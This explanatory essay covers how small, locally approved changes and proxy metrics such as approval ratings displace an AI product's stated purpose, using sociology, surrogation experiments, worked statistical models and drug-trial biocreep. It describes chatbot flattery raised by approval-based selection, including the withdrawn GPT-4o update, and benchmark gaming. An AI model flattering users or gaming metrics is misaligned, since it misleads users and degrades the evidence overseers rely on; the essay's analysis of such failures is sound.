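# Incremental goal displacement in AI products: how small justified changes replace a stated purpose, and how to detect it

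## What goal displacement is, and how AI products are changed

Goal displacement occurs when something that was only a means to an organization's stated purpose, or a measure of it, replaces that purpose. Sociologists have described it in political parties, government agencies and hospitals for more than a century. It is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) products because the companies that build or deploy them change them often, usually in small steps, and judge many of those steps by numbers.

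In a simple example from customer service, a company buys a chatbot that drafts replies for its support staff and flags difficult queries. A person still reads every draft and decides what to send. The drafts are good, so the company lets the chatbot handle a few categories on its own, such as password resets and delivery dates. Customers wait less and each conversation costs less, so the company adds more categories. Eventually so few queries reach the first tier of the support desk that the company closes it. *The Architecture of AI Transformation* (Wolfe, Choe and Kidd, 2025) describes this path as a general pattern and does not document a particular firm. It argues that efficiency gains justify each step, while the steps together erode what the staff can do and what the organization learns. It attributes the drift to the metrics used, response time and cost per interaction, which improve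 at every stage.

Whether the result is a failure depends on what the company said it wanted. A company that wanted cheap answers got them, but one that said the chatbot would make its support staff better at solving customers' problems now has hardly any support staff left. Wolfe and colleagues describe the second case, writing that organizations often drift toward a smaller human role even when they set out to enlarge it.

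Goal displacement of this kind is incremental, and four conditions define it:

1. A purpose is on record. The organization has said in writing what the product is for.
2. The product reached its present state through a series of decisions.
3. Each decision passed a local test, meaning a check that people applied to that one change, such as a cost comparison or a safety review.
4. The end state fails the purpose by the purpose's own standard.

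The first condition prevents critics from judging a product by their own wishes. The third excludes fraud and carelessness, where somebody faked the result or skipped the check. The fourth is the hardest to establish, because many written purposes, such as empowering people, are too vague for anyone to show that a product has failed them. A promise that staff will solve more problems at the first contact can be checked by counting. None of the four conditions requires anyone to be at fault or to benefit. A dictionary entry, *goals-displacement*, adds that the new goals frequently serve the interests of employees. That may well be true, but a product can lose its purpose without any of the staff gaining from it.

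### Where the idea comes from

The dictionary credits the first observation to Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist who attended congresses of Germany's Social Democratic Party as a young socialist and left the party in 1907. In *Political Parties* (1911), he asked why organizations founded in the name of equality end up ruled by a few. *Oligarchy*, an English selection from the book, starts with the precautions of the early labour movement. A league of Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect its chief, and its negotiators needed written authority signed by every member. Some English unions filled their posts by rotation or by lot.

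Growth made these arrangements unworkable. Ten thousand members cannot meet and debate, and a negotiator has to know the law. People with that knowledge need training and a salary, so from 1906 a party school in Berlin prepared candidates for office. Each change met a practical need but moved control further from the members. Michels heard this defended, even on the radical wing, on the grounds that organization was the only way to achieve socialism, so the party should give up democracy wherever it conflicted with organization. This defence is a very clear case of a means turning into an end.

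The encyclopedia article *Michels, Robert* describes the displacement as a shift from an ultimate goal, a socialist society, to an instrumental one, keeping the organization alive. It also stresses that Michels looked for the cause more in the organization's needs than in the motives of its leaders, who often believed in the democracy they were undermining. This part of his account applies best to a modern company. His claim that oligarchy is inevitable, the "iron law of oligarchy", applies less well. The same article complains that he used "oligarchy" for some ten different tendencies, which leaves the word with little meaning. *Organizations*, an encyclopedia survey of the field by Blau, Perrow and colleagues, also gives a counterexample. The International Typographical Union kept a working two-party system, and no permanent ruling group took hold. Strong locals and members' clubs gave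 the opposition a base.

The American sociologist Robert Merton described one way goal displacement happens in a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). A bureaucracy needs officials to behave reliably to be effective, so it trains them to be devoted to the rules and ties their promotion and pensions to that devotion. As a margin of safety, it instils more devotion than the work requires. Officials then come to value the rules for their own sake and lose sight of their purpose, so that, in Merton's phrase, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value." When a case comes up that nobody foresaw when the rules were written, the officials cannot adapt.

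His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen declared his intention to become an American citizen in 1927, and the law required five years of continuous residence. The naturalization bureau ruled that the Antarctic expedition had broken his residence, although he had travelled on an American-flagged ship, with an American expedition, to a base in territory that Americans had explored and occupied. Counting the base as American soil would have involved the bureau in international questions outside its authority.

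The Balchen case is goal displacement, but it does not meet the four conditions above because there was no series of decisions. The rule stayed the same, and a new situation exposed the displacement. Merton also explains why insiders often miss the problem. He writes that people for whom the rules have come to carry a meaning of their own seldom fully see that the rules have stopped working. The obvious reply, which Charles Perrow makes in the part of *Organizations* on goals, is that many organizations would fall into disorder if every employee were free to drop a rule based on their own view of its purpose.

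Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) comes closer to the incremental pattern. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federal agency that Congress set up in 1933 to develop a poor river basin, and it had to work among hostile local interests. It responded by bringing some of its opponents into its leadership, which Selznick called cooptation. According to Perrow's summary of the study, the agency had to win local support for public electric power by steering help and resources to relatively well-off farmers, at the expense of needy ones. An abstract on the blog page *tva and grass roots* (2017) presents the book as an account of how political pressure thwarted ideals, and lists goal displacement among the processes by which major projects fail. In *On Sustaining Research Agendas*, a talk for the book's fiftieth anniversary, Selznick (2015) warned against separating an organization's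 means from its moral ends and against letting cooptation compromise too many of its goals. He seems to accept that an organization must make some compromises to get anything done. The problem is their combined effect, which nobody at the TVA had to approve.

Perrow distinguishes official goals, which an organization puts in its public statements, from operative goals, which an observer infers from the policies it actually follows. According to UNC's *SOCI110 Module 2*, a set of course notes, official goals provide legitimacy, while operative goals direct employees and supply the criteria for judging their performance. The two can change at very different speeds. In a general hospital that Perrow studied, control passed from the trustees to the doctors and then to the administrators. The official statements changed only gradually and did not reflect most of what changed in practice. The hospital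 turned from serving poor Jewish patients to serving middle-class ones, Jewish and gentile, gave research more weight relative to teaching, and started programmes that competed with other hospitals.

For an AI product, the sentence on the company's website is usually an official goal, and the figure that a team must raise this quarter is an operative one. This is a problem for the first of the four conditions, because official goals tend to be too vague. Kerr (1975) quotes a description of them as "purposely vague and general" and adds that they usually offend nobody. To be useful, a stated purpose has to be more specific than a mission statement, such as one set out in a product announcement, a contract, a design document, or a published rule for how the model should behave.

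Perrow was also wary of the literature as a whole, arguing that many of its examples have nothing to do with goals. Some show a method that nobody updated when circumstances changed, or one that never worked well. In others, the researcher held the organization to an unrealistic standard. He also pointed out that almost any end is a means to some further end, so an observer can find or deny displacement nearly anywhere by choosing which end to treat as the goal. Requiring a written purpose, and a failure by that purpose's own standard, is meant to meet this objection, but it does so only in part because someone still has to choose which document counts.

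### What the term leaves out

People use "drift" for several problems that need different remedies. One is a metric that was wrong from the start. Companies often use a proxy metric, a quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. Kerr describes systems that reward the behaviour the rewarder is trying to discourage and don't reward the behaviour the rewarder wants. A company that judges a support chatbot from its first day by how few customers reach a human being has made this mistake, because a customer who gives up counts as a success. This mistake can be found at launch, whereas incremental displacement begins with steps that do serve the purpose, so an audit of the first year would find nothing wrong.

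Incremental displacement also differs from a single bad decision, where a company ships a change, the product gets worse, and engineers can find the change and undo it. When OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, the episode looked at first like a single bad decision. As a rough test, if undoing one change restores the product's purpose, that change was the problem. After incremental displacement, undoing the latest change only restores a version that had already moved almost as far from the purpose.

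The third confusion is with goal drift in AI agents. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task through many actions, such as searching files, writing code and sending messages. During a long run it can lose track of what its user asked for, which researchers often call goal drift. This is a change in the model's behaviour within a single run, and restarting the agent may fix it. Incremental goal displacement comes from decisions people make about the product over months or years, and it can happen while the model follows every instruction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to connect the two levels. It defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and it requires the lower-level goals in an organization to stay aligned with the higher-level ones. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI system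 gaining it. A company whose quarterly targets no longer align with its purpose has lost some control over its own product, even though every component works.

Incremental displacement is related to Scott Snook's practical drift and Diane Vaughan's normalization of deviance, but those ideas concern people who depart from their own rules or standards, and incremental displacement can happen even when everyone follows the rules. When an organization openly adopts a new goal, sociologists call it goal succession.

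### How a deployed AI product changes

The second and third conditions speak of decisions and local tests. In an AI company these have a fairly standard form.

An AI product has several parts, though users see it as one thing. The central part is a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. The other parts include standing instructions written by the company, filters, an interface, and settings for price and speed. A model update replaces the model with a retrained or entirely new one, often under the same product name. The update can also change traits that nobody decided to change. A programmer who repairs a date calculation can normally leave the rest of the software alone, but retraining a model to be more concise may also make it blunter or less willing to explain its reasons.

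Much of this retraining scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called a reward signal, may come from paid raters who compare two answers, users who click a thumbs-up, or another model. Engineers choose what goes into the score and how much each part counts, so changing it is a decision about the product, though it may look like a technical adjustment.

Before any customer sees the new version, engineers run offline tests. They give it a prepared set of questions or tasks and grade the results on, for example, accuracy, refusal of dangerous requests, or code quality. These tests are quick and repeatable, but they cover only what somebody thought to include.

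The next step is often an A/B test, an experiment that gives two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares the results. Suppose a company gives the current chatbot to one million users and a candidate to another million. Within a week, 40.0 percent of the first group and 40.3 percent of the second come back. In groups of that size, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.07 percentage points, so the company can be confident that the candidate caused most of the difference. Randomization makes this strong evidence about cause, far stronger than a comparison of this month's figures with last month's. But the test shows only which of the two versions brings more people back within a week. It doesn't show why they came back, or how either version compares with the one the company launched two years earlier.

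The results go to a launch review, the meeting or written procedure that decides whether a change ships. Reviewers might see the offline scores, the A/B result, a note from the safety team and a cost estimate. A sensible reviewer approves a candidate that beats the current version on most measures and is not noticeably worse on any. This is the usual form of the local test in the third condition. Companies differ in how formal they make the review, and small changes to the instructions or the interface may need only one colleague's approval.

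Usage targets influence the product before the launch review, when teams decide what to build. A usage target is a number that managers set for how much people should use the product, such as weekly users by the end of the year or messages per user per day. It isn't tied to any particular change, and a reviewer may never mention it. But a team that must add ten million weekly users by December will bring different candidate changes to the review than a team without that target, and reviewers can only choose among the candidates they get.

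## How a measure takes over from the purpose

A usage target usually begins as a proxy metric, because managers cannot see directly whether a product does people any good. The proxy can then replace the purpose in stages. Managers start using it to make decisions, then to judge employees, and eventually those employees mistake it for the purpose. There is usually a sensible reason for every step except the last.

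### From an unseen purpose to a visible count

Warner and Havens (1968), in *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals*, argued that intangible goals are the most easily displaced because they give people little guidance about what to do and no clear sign of whether they have succeeded. More tangible activities then take their place. A courier firm that promises delivery by noon is fairly safe because anyone can check when a parcel arrives. An AI tutor meant to help students understand mathematics is much more exposed. The company knows by evening how many students opened the app, but their understanding shows months later, in an exam or a job the company never hears about.

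The vague purposes that are hardest to hold a product to are therefore also the ones most exposed to displacement.

The American sociologist Peter Blau observed the later steps of goal displacement in a state employment agency and described them in *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955). The agency existed to find suitable jobs for people out of work. Its supervisors at first counted how many interviews each official held, which was reasonable because officials had to interview people before they could place them. But the officials knew that the count affected their ratings, so they had a reason to finish each interview quickly and no reason to spend half an hour searching the files for a job that would suit a difficult client.

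The agency then replaced the single count with eight indicators, including the number of clients an official sent to employers, the number who got the job, and the ratios between these figures. Officials now paid more attention to placing people, but they also began to compete for vacancies. Some broke the rules by hiding new openings from their colleagues so that their own clients would fill them, and another official's better-suited client might never hear of the job. Blau compared two groups of officials and found that the more cooperative group filled a larger share of its openings, although in the competitive group the officials who hoarded the most openings had the best individual records.

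The better statistics helped, but they also created a new gap between the measure and the purpose, because they recorded what each official achieved, while the purpose was a goal for the whole office. An AI company that replaces message counts with a more carefully chosen measure should expect a similar gap.

The officials who rushed their interviews did not have to falsify anything. Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!*, an article for management accountants, distinguishes false records from operational distortion, where people change their real behaviour to improve the figure without improving the result. In its example, an IT help desk rates technicians by the number of requests they close per shift, so they pick the easy requests and leave the difficult ones waiting for weeks, even though the records of closed requests are accurate. Operational distortion is also the problem to look for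 when a US insurer compares nursing-home stays with the forecasts of a program called nH Predict, when employers count the tokens (small units of text) that their staff's AI tools process, or when engineers set the weights in a reward signal.

### When people believe the measure

A technician who closes easy requests may know that this is bad service, but in the last step the technician no longer knows it. Accounting researchers call this surrogation, which means treating a measure as if it were the goal it represents. Merton explained a similar change as a shift of feelings from the organization's aims to its rules, while the accounting researchers attribute surrogation to people's habit of answering an easier question in place of a hard one. According to *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business* (Harris and Tayler, 2019), this substitution requires three conditions: the objective is abstract,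 the metric is concrete and conspicuous, and the employee accepts the substitution, at least subconsciously.

Harris and Tayler's main case is the American bank Wells Fargo, whose employees opened 3.5 million accounts without the customers' consent. The bank's strategy was to build long-term relationships with customers, and it tracked this by cross-selling, the number of products each customer held. Its chief executive's slogan for the target was "Eight is great". Harris and Tayler argue that the bank never had a cross-selling strategy, only a cross-selling metric, and that measurement was the real source of the scandal. Pursuing the metric damaged the relationships it was supposed to track. In the first quarter of 2017, the bank's credit card applications were 42 percent lower than a year earlier.

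The case is weaker evidence for surrogation than they suggest. An employee who opens an account in a customer's name without asking probably doesn't believe that this builds a relationship, and the employees under investigation mostly blamed pressure from above. The case also falls outside incremental displacement as defined here, which excludes fraud. The managers are a better example. An internal investigation found that they thought it acceptable to sell ten low-quality accounts to get one good one, and that they called the products customers did not need "slippage", so they may well have stopped asking what the accounts were for.

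Experiments can separate belief from pressure more cleanly. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, named the phenomenon surrogation and ran two experiments on how pay affects it. Participants played the role of managers, and their pay depended on either one measure of a strategic goal or several measures of the same goal. Surrogation was more common among those paid on one measure. The researchers argue that using several measures reminds people that no one figure captures the goal.

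In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) had eighty people recruited online read a business case and make decisions as if they were managers. Akinyele randomly assigned each person either fixed or performance pay, and a description of the company's culture as either controlling or flexible. Those on performance pay surrogated significantly more, and the culture made no detectable difference. The null result for culture is weak evidence about real companies, because each of the four conditions had only about twenty people and participants only read about the culture. The effect of pay is more believable because it agrees with the earlier work.

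Jeremiah Bentley's experiment, which Strategic Finance describes in detail, is the most useful of these because it followed people after the pressure had gone. Bentley asked experienced chess players to bet on the winners of a series of games. For each position, they saw the board and the material count, a tally of the pieces left. The count is a fair guide to who is winning, but it ignores where the pieces stand. A chess program's score takes account of both. In one pair of games, the program scored the leading side's advantage at 4.34 and 4.36, while the material count was 4 in the first game and 0 in the second. A good player should bet about the same on both, so betting more on games like the first shows a bias toward the measure.

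The players bet in three rounds of ten positions each. In the first and third rounds they bet for themselves, and in the second they bet on behalf of a boss. The boss divided a bonus among four employees and saw the material counts and the bets, but never the boards. All the players wrote a few sentences explaining each bet, but only half knew that the boss would read them.

The players whose explanations went unread shifted their bets toward the material count in the second round, which was sensible because the boss had little else to judge them by. They were still biased toward it in the third round, when there was no boss to impress and the bias could only lower their own winnings. Players whose explanations reached the boss bet much as before throughout. Since both groups wrote explanations, the remedy seems to have been having a reader who could reward good judgement, while writing did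 little by itself. The experiment shows that removing a target doesn't immediately restore people's earlier judgement, but a few rounds of betting can't show how long the bias would last in an office.

Taking part in choosing the goal also helps. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that people who helped select a strategy surrogated less. They were surprised that deliberating about the strategy without choosing it did not have this effect. All-staff meetings about a company's mission may therefore do little to reduce surrogation. A product team also lacks this protection if management sets both its purpose and its quarterly target.

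Attention may matter too. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* found that greater brain activity and longer response times were associated with less surrogation. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that people substitute the measure for the purpose when they decide quickly. A launch review that covers many changes leaves little time for each.

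### Goodhart's law and a worked example

A measure can also fail while everyone remembers its purpose. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later generalized this into what is now known as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value as a measure once people start aiming at it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. A benchmark is valid only while its scores correlate with the ability it is meant to detect. Developers weaken that correlation when they train on data that contains the test questions, report results selectively, or tune a model to the tastes of the people who rate it.

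Strathern's wording doesn't tell a company when its measure will fail, or whether the failure will be harmless. A small model makes this clearer. Suppose a company compares candidate versions of a chatbot by a proxy P, such as the share of answers that users approve. Two things raise approval, the quality of the answers (Q) and flattery (F):

P = Q + F

Users benefit from quality, but flattery costs them something, because it leaves them with false confidence or bad decisions. The true value of a version is therefore

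U = Q − cF

where c is the harm that one unit of flattery does. Suppose also that Q and F vary independently among the candidates and that F has a variance of 1. Variance measures how widely the candidates differ. Whether choosing by P raises or lowers U depends on how the two move together, which is their covariance:

Cov(P, U) = Var(Q) − c × Var(F) = Var(Q) − c

The cross terms vanish because Q and F are independent. If both are normally distributed, the expected change in U for a version one unit of P above average is (Var(Q) − c) / (Var(Q) + 1). The denominator is always positive, so U is expected to rise if Var(Q) is larger than c and fall if it is smaller.

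Let c be 0.5. In the product's first year, some candidates fix serious errors and others don't, so their quality varies widely and Var(Q) is 1. Var(Q) − c is then +0.5, so the rule helps. Two years later, the engineers have fixed the obvious errors. The remaining candidates are about equally accurate and differ mostly in manner, so Var(Q) has fallen to 0.25. Var(Q) − c is now −0.25, and the same rule does harm. The table gives the average result when the company tests ten candidates and ships the one with the highest P.

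| Var(Q) among the candidates | Gain in P | Change in quality | Change in flattery | Change in true value U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | +2.18 | +1.09 | +1.09 | +0.54 |
| 0.50 | +1.88 | +0.63 | +1.26 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | +1.72 | +0.34 | +1.38 | −0.34 |

The company sees only the gains in the second column. These shrink a little, as gains do in any maturing product, and nothing shows the company when they stop being good for users. Two launches under the conditions in the bottom row harm users more than one launch under the conditions in the top row helps them. No employee has cheated or forgotten the purpose, and quality improves with every launch, though by less each time.

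Even a careful company could miss this. Suppose it checked its proxy in the first year by measuring true value directly in a sample of candidates. It would have found a modest positive correlation between P and U, about +0.32, and might have approved the proxy on that basis. By the time Var(Q) is 0.25, the correlation is about −0.32, so the first-year result, though correct at the time, no longer supports using the proxy.

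The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that flattery can keep increasing after quality gains run out. This seems plausible for a chatbot, which can always become a little warmer, but if the candidates also became alike in flattery, the harm would shrink. The other assumption is that quality and flattery are independent. If the better candidates also tended to be more flattering, the covariance would gain an extra term, (1 − c) × Cov(Q, F), which helps as long as c is below 1, but not much. With Var(Q) at 0.25 and c at 0.5, even a perfect correlation between quality and flattery would only bring the covariance back to zero.

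The value of c determines whether a degraded proxy is wasteful or dangerous. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses a simpler model, equivalent to the example above with c set to zero, in which the proxy equals the true value plus harmless random noise. Choosing by the proxy then always does some good, although much of the apparent gain may not be real. With Var(Q) at 0.25, only a fifth of it would be.

### When a measure is still worth using

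Defenders of metrics reply that companies have to decide somehow. Without a measure, the most senior or most confident person usually wins, and neither has any special knowledge of what users need. An A/B test allows a junior engineer to show that the director's favourite feature makes the product worse. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don’t Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, a direct answer to Harris and Tayler, compares their complaint to blaming speedometers for drunk driving. IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work* also points out that firms that use subjective evaluation to reward hard-to-measure tasks are likely to incur significant costs in managing it.

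This reply is largely right, and few of the critics deny it. Harris and Tayler call measurement the only way a business can make sense of its results, and the historian Jerry Muller, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review, objects to "metric fixation", not to metrics. But unlike a speedometer, which stays accurate however closely the driver watches it, approval ratings become a worse guide to quality because the company keeps using them to make choices.

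Imperfect proxies also have quantitative support. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) simulated a company deciding which tested changes to launch, and added up the value lost by launching harmful changes and holding back good ones. Compared with relying only on users whose real outcome was known, deciding by a plain short-term proxy cut this loss by 57 percent, and deciding by a statistical index that predicted the real outcome from short-term signals cut it by 52 percent. The plain proxy did better despite its bias because it used data from every user and a launch decision depends mostly on whether an effect is positive or negative. This is a strong argument for using proxies, but it holds only while the bias is too small to reverse the sign of the effect, as it does in the flattery example. In other fields, statisticians call this danger the surrogate paradox. *Evaluating Surrogates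 in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) explains that a treatment can improve a measure and worsen the real outcome even when the two are strongly associated.

A proxy remains sound as long as the available ways of raising it mostly serve the purpose. Some proxies are so close to the purpose that confusing the two does no damage. Harris and Tayler give the example of a factory that judges the quality of its ball bearings by whether their diameter is within a tiny margin of ten millimetres. A manager who thinks only about the diameter will still make good bearings. If the factory judged quality by the number of customer returns, the manager could lower that number without improving the bearings, by persuading customers to book returns as repairs. The share of users who come back to a chatbot is more like the number of returns than the diameter, because it too can improve without the product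 getting better.

How hard a company optimizes for a proxy also matters. Searching through thousands of versions applies far more pressure than picking the better of two. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on what happens as this pressure grows. The proxy stays useful if exceptionally good versions are more common than versions that score exceptionally well for the wrong reasons. If they are less common, the proxy can become useless or harmful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result about AI agents that maximize a proxy for what people want. However little information about the true goal goes into the proxy, some proxy exists that improves on the present state of affairs, provided that the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The theorem doesn't specify how limited they must be for a particular product.

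A proxy can stop tracking the real outcome, so someone has to keep comparing the two, using current candidates rather than those from the first year. It also helps to know why a figure rose. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that industry practitioners were generally sceptical of elaborate "black box" indices and preferred simpler measures, because decision-makers often need to know what moved an index in a given experiment. For the chatbot, that means asking how much of a rise in approval came from better answers and how much from a warmer tone.

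Intermountain Healthcare, a hospital group, began tracking whether its doctors waited at least four weeks before ordering scans or more invasive treatment for lower back pain, because most cases go away by themselves within weeks. The risk was that doctors would start to treat waiting as the goal. According to Harris and Tayler, Intermountain involved its doctors in forming the strategy and paid no bonus for the figure. It also set the target at 80 percent, since some patients need immediate treatment and a perfect score would have meant that doctors were failing them. The evidence that this worked comes mainly from an Intermountain executive and a doctor who helped to design it, but the target itself is well made, because doctors can see from it that waiting is expected to be wrong for about one patient in five.

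## How small approved changes add up to a large loss

Even a company with a perfect measure of user benefit can make its product steadily worse, because each A/B test compares a candidate with the version people use now. If the candidate ships, it becomes the version that the next candidate has to match. This moving baseline already includes whatever the product lost in earlier releases, so later tests cannot detect those losses.

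### Forty releases

Suppose a company follows up with a sample of its chatbot's users and scores how well each one solved the problem they came with. The scores vary widely, and the standard deviation (SD) measures how much. Each new release lowers the average score by 0.005 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, one release moves the typical user from the 50th percentile of the earlier scores to about the 49.8th.

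The company tests each release on 10,000 users per group. At that size, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/10,000), or about 0.014 SD, which is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. The real loss, 0.005 SD, is about a third as large. The company flags a release as harmful if it scores more than 1.96 standard errors below the current version, a common threshold. This test flags a release with no effect 2.5 percent of the time and one that leaves users 0.005 SD worse off 5.4 percent of the time, so it hardly distinguishes the two.

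After 40 releases, the product has lost 0.2 SD, or about 14 standard errors. The typical user now does only as well as a user at the 42nd percentile did at launch. The table compares the company's usual test with a test of the same size against the launch version.

| Releases since launch | Loss since launch (SD) | Chance of flagging harm against the previous version | Chance of flagging harm against the launch version |
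|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 5% | 29% |
| 8 | 0.04 | 5% | 81% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 5% | over 99% |
| 40 | 0.20 | 5% | over 99% |

On average the company would flag about two of the 40 releases, and blocking them would reduce the total loss only from 0.20 to 0.19 SD. Stopping two harmful releases might also falsely reassure reviewers that the process works. Adding up the test results of the releases that shipped would reveal only part of the remaining loss, about 0.13 SD, because the blocked releases are the ones with the worst measurements.

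Larger tests can detect smaller losses, but to catch a loss of 0.005 SD four times out of five, the company would need about 630,000 users per group. That is feasible for return visits, which its servers already record, but following up with that many people to ask whether they solved their problem would be expensive. Even larger tests would still miss very small losses. With a million users per group, a loss of 0.0005 SD would pass as easily as a loss of 0.005 SD did before, although it would take 400 releases to reach the same total loss.

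The weakest assumption here is that every release does harm. If each release were equally likely to raise or lower the score by 0.005 SD, the changes would mostly cancel, and after 40 releases the product would typically be within about 0.03 SD of where it started. A large loss requires something that keeps pushing the score down. Choosing releases by user approval can do this once flattery has become easier to increase than quality. Cost-cutting can also do it, since a smaller model or a shorter answer saves money on every conversation, and reviewers approve one such saving after another because users don't seem to notice.

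### Why the comparisons do not chain

No version in the example is noticeably worse than the one before it, yet the last is plainly worse than the first. This can happen because "not noticeably worse than", unlike "worse than", is not transitive. Version 3 can be noticeably worse than version 1 even if neither step between them was noticeable. A launch review that compares only neighbouring versions does not measure the total decline.

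Quinn (1990) built *The puzzle of the self-torturer* on this gap. A man agrees to wear a device that gives him an electric current. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the steps between them are too small for him to feel. At the start of each week he may try out different settings, but the dial then returns to its previous position, and he can only leave it there or advance it by one. He receives $10,000 for every advance, according to The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do* (2009), a report on a seminar about the puzzle. Each week he seems to have a good reason to advance, because he gets the money and feels no difference, but if he advances every week, he ends up in excruciating pain.

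Quinn thought many people were in a similar position. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), he points out that one more bite of food gives pleasure without making anyone look fatter, but very many bites do make people look fatter.

The self-torturer knows more than most launch reviewers, because his weekly experiments let him compare setting 0 with setting 900 directly. He can still go wrong, because each week he chooses only between two neighbouring settings, so knowing the total effect is not enough to stop him. Quinn's solution was that he should choose an acceptable stopping point and stick to it. But when he reaches that point, he still prefers to go one step further, and under a standard theory of rational choice he should not pass up an option he prefers all things considered.

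An AI company that set a limit on the total loss since launch would face the same difficulty. The release that pushed the loss past the limit would look as harmless as the ones already approved, and the team that built it could fairly call its rejection arbitrary. The company can measure the total loss with a holdback group, a random group of users who stay on an old version, but it still has to decide beforehand how much loss is too much.

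Small decisions can also add up across many people. In *The tyranny of small decisions*, the economist Alfred Kahn (1966) considers a hundred consumers who each choose some option, so that the market produces the sum of their choices. The same people would not necessarily have voted for that sum if asked directly. In a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), Kahn blames "the narrowness of the contexts" in which consumers make their choices.

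With a chatbot, the small decisions are clicks and return visits. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a slightly more agreeable answer is judging only that answer, not what the chatbot should be like after its developers have trained it on millions of such clicks. Kahn claimed only that the combined result of small decisions may differ from what people want, so it is quite possible that users would choose that result. To find out, the company would have to ask them about the whole change, for example by letting them compare the old and new versions side by side.

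### Changes that do harm only together

Changes that are harmless separately can also cause harm together, which statisticians call an interaction. Suppose one team lets a chatbot remember what users have told it, and another team makes its tone more supportive. Memory with a neutral tone is convenient, and a supportive tone without memory has little effect once a conversation ends. With both changes, the chatbot might remember a user's quarrel with a colleague and take the user's side every day for a month.

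A moving baseline can help here, because if the company ships the memory feature before it tests the new tone, that test includes the combination. Teams miss the combined effect when they test their changes at the same time on separate groups of users, because nobody in either group has both. Suppose a company tests ten changes this way in one month. None has any effect alone, but every pair lowers user benefit by 0.005 SD when both are present. Ten changes make 45 pairs, so shipping them all lowers user benefit by 0.225 SD, more than the 40 releases did.

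Testing the combined release against a version with none of the changes would easily reveal the harm, even with 10,000 users per group. Making the ten tests larger would not, because the harm does not occur in any of their groups. OpenAI later gave a similar account of its flattering GPT-4o update, saying that changes that each looked beneficial may have done harm when combined.

### Biocreep in drug trials

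Medical statisticians have worried about moving baselines since at least 2003. When an effective treatment exists, giving patients a placebo is often unethical, so researchers compare a new treatment with the standard one. Doctors may accept a slightly weaker effect if the new treatment is safer, cheaper or easier to take. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the loss of effect is smaller than the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss the researchers decided beforehand to accept. They conclude that the new treatment is non-inferior only if the confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, excludes a loss as large as the margin (Mo, Lim and colleagues, *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, 2020).

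This test is stricter than the one in the release example, where a release passes unless the data show harm, so a small, uninformative test works in its favour. A new drug passes only if the data rule out a large loss. But the margin still applies to one step at a time. Suppose the AI company makes user benefit a guardrail metric, a quantity that no change may worsen by more than a set margin, and sets the margin at 0.02 SD. Forty releases could then lower user benefit by a total of 0.8 SD without any of them breaking the rule. Larger tests would not prevent this. With a million users per group, a release that lowered user benefit by 0.005 SD would pass almost every time, because the data would clearly show that the loss was within the margin.

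Researchers call the medical version of this problem biocreep. Drug B is slightly worse than drug A but within the accepted margin, so it becomes the standard for testing drug C. After several rounds, doctors may be prescribing something that barely works. The same can happen with the length of a treatment. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* describes how researchers could keep testing a shorter course against the last one they accepted, losing some efficacy each time. The design avoids this by comparing all the durations in a single trial.

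How often biocreep would happen depends on the conditions. In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2010), Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated chains of 11 trials, one against a placebo followed by ten non-inferiority trials, and ran each set of conditions a thousand times. A new drug had to keep at least half of the standard drug's advantage over placebo. When each drug worked equally well in every trial, biocreep was rare. Under most conditions, fewer than 2 percent of chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug, and the highest rate was 6 percent.

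The likely reason is that the simulated researchers kept track of each new drug's advantage over placebo. After each approval, they estimated that advantage by adding up the results along the chain, and they used the estimate to set the next requirement. This method depends on the earlier results still being true. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also simulated a population in which the share of patients who could benefit from this type of drug fell from 95 to 45 percent over the 11 trials. In that population, ineffective drugs won approval in up to 16.3 percent of chains, and harmful ones in up to 4.9 percent. Larger trials gave less protection than before. When the simulated researchers also treated their estimate of the standard drug's effect as exact, the figure for ineffective drugs reached 48 percent.

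The chains that went wrong also tended to begin with a trial that overstated the first drug's effect, which made the later drugs look better than they were. An AI company that adds up its test results since launch can expect similar problems. Its early users may have been enthusiasts who benefited from features that its present users ignore, so the gains it recorded then may no longer exist.

Real trials have been more reassuring than these worst cases. Soonawala, Middelburg and colleagues (2010), in *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials*, combined 170 published trials and found an average relative risk of 0.994. A figure below 1 favours the new treatment, so the new treatments were on average about as good as the old ones. This was despite a generous median margin of 1.31, which only required a trial to rule out a 31 percent increase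 in bad outcomes. Soonawala and colleagues caution that journals may have published the more favourable trials.

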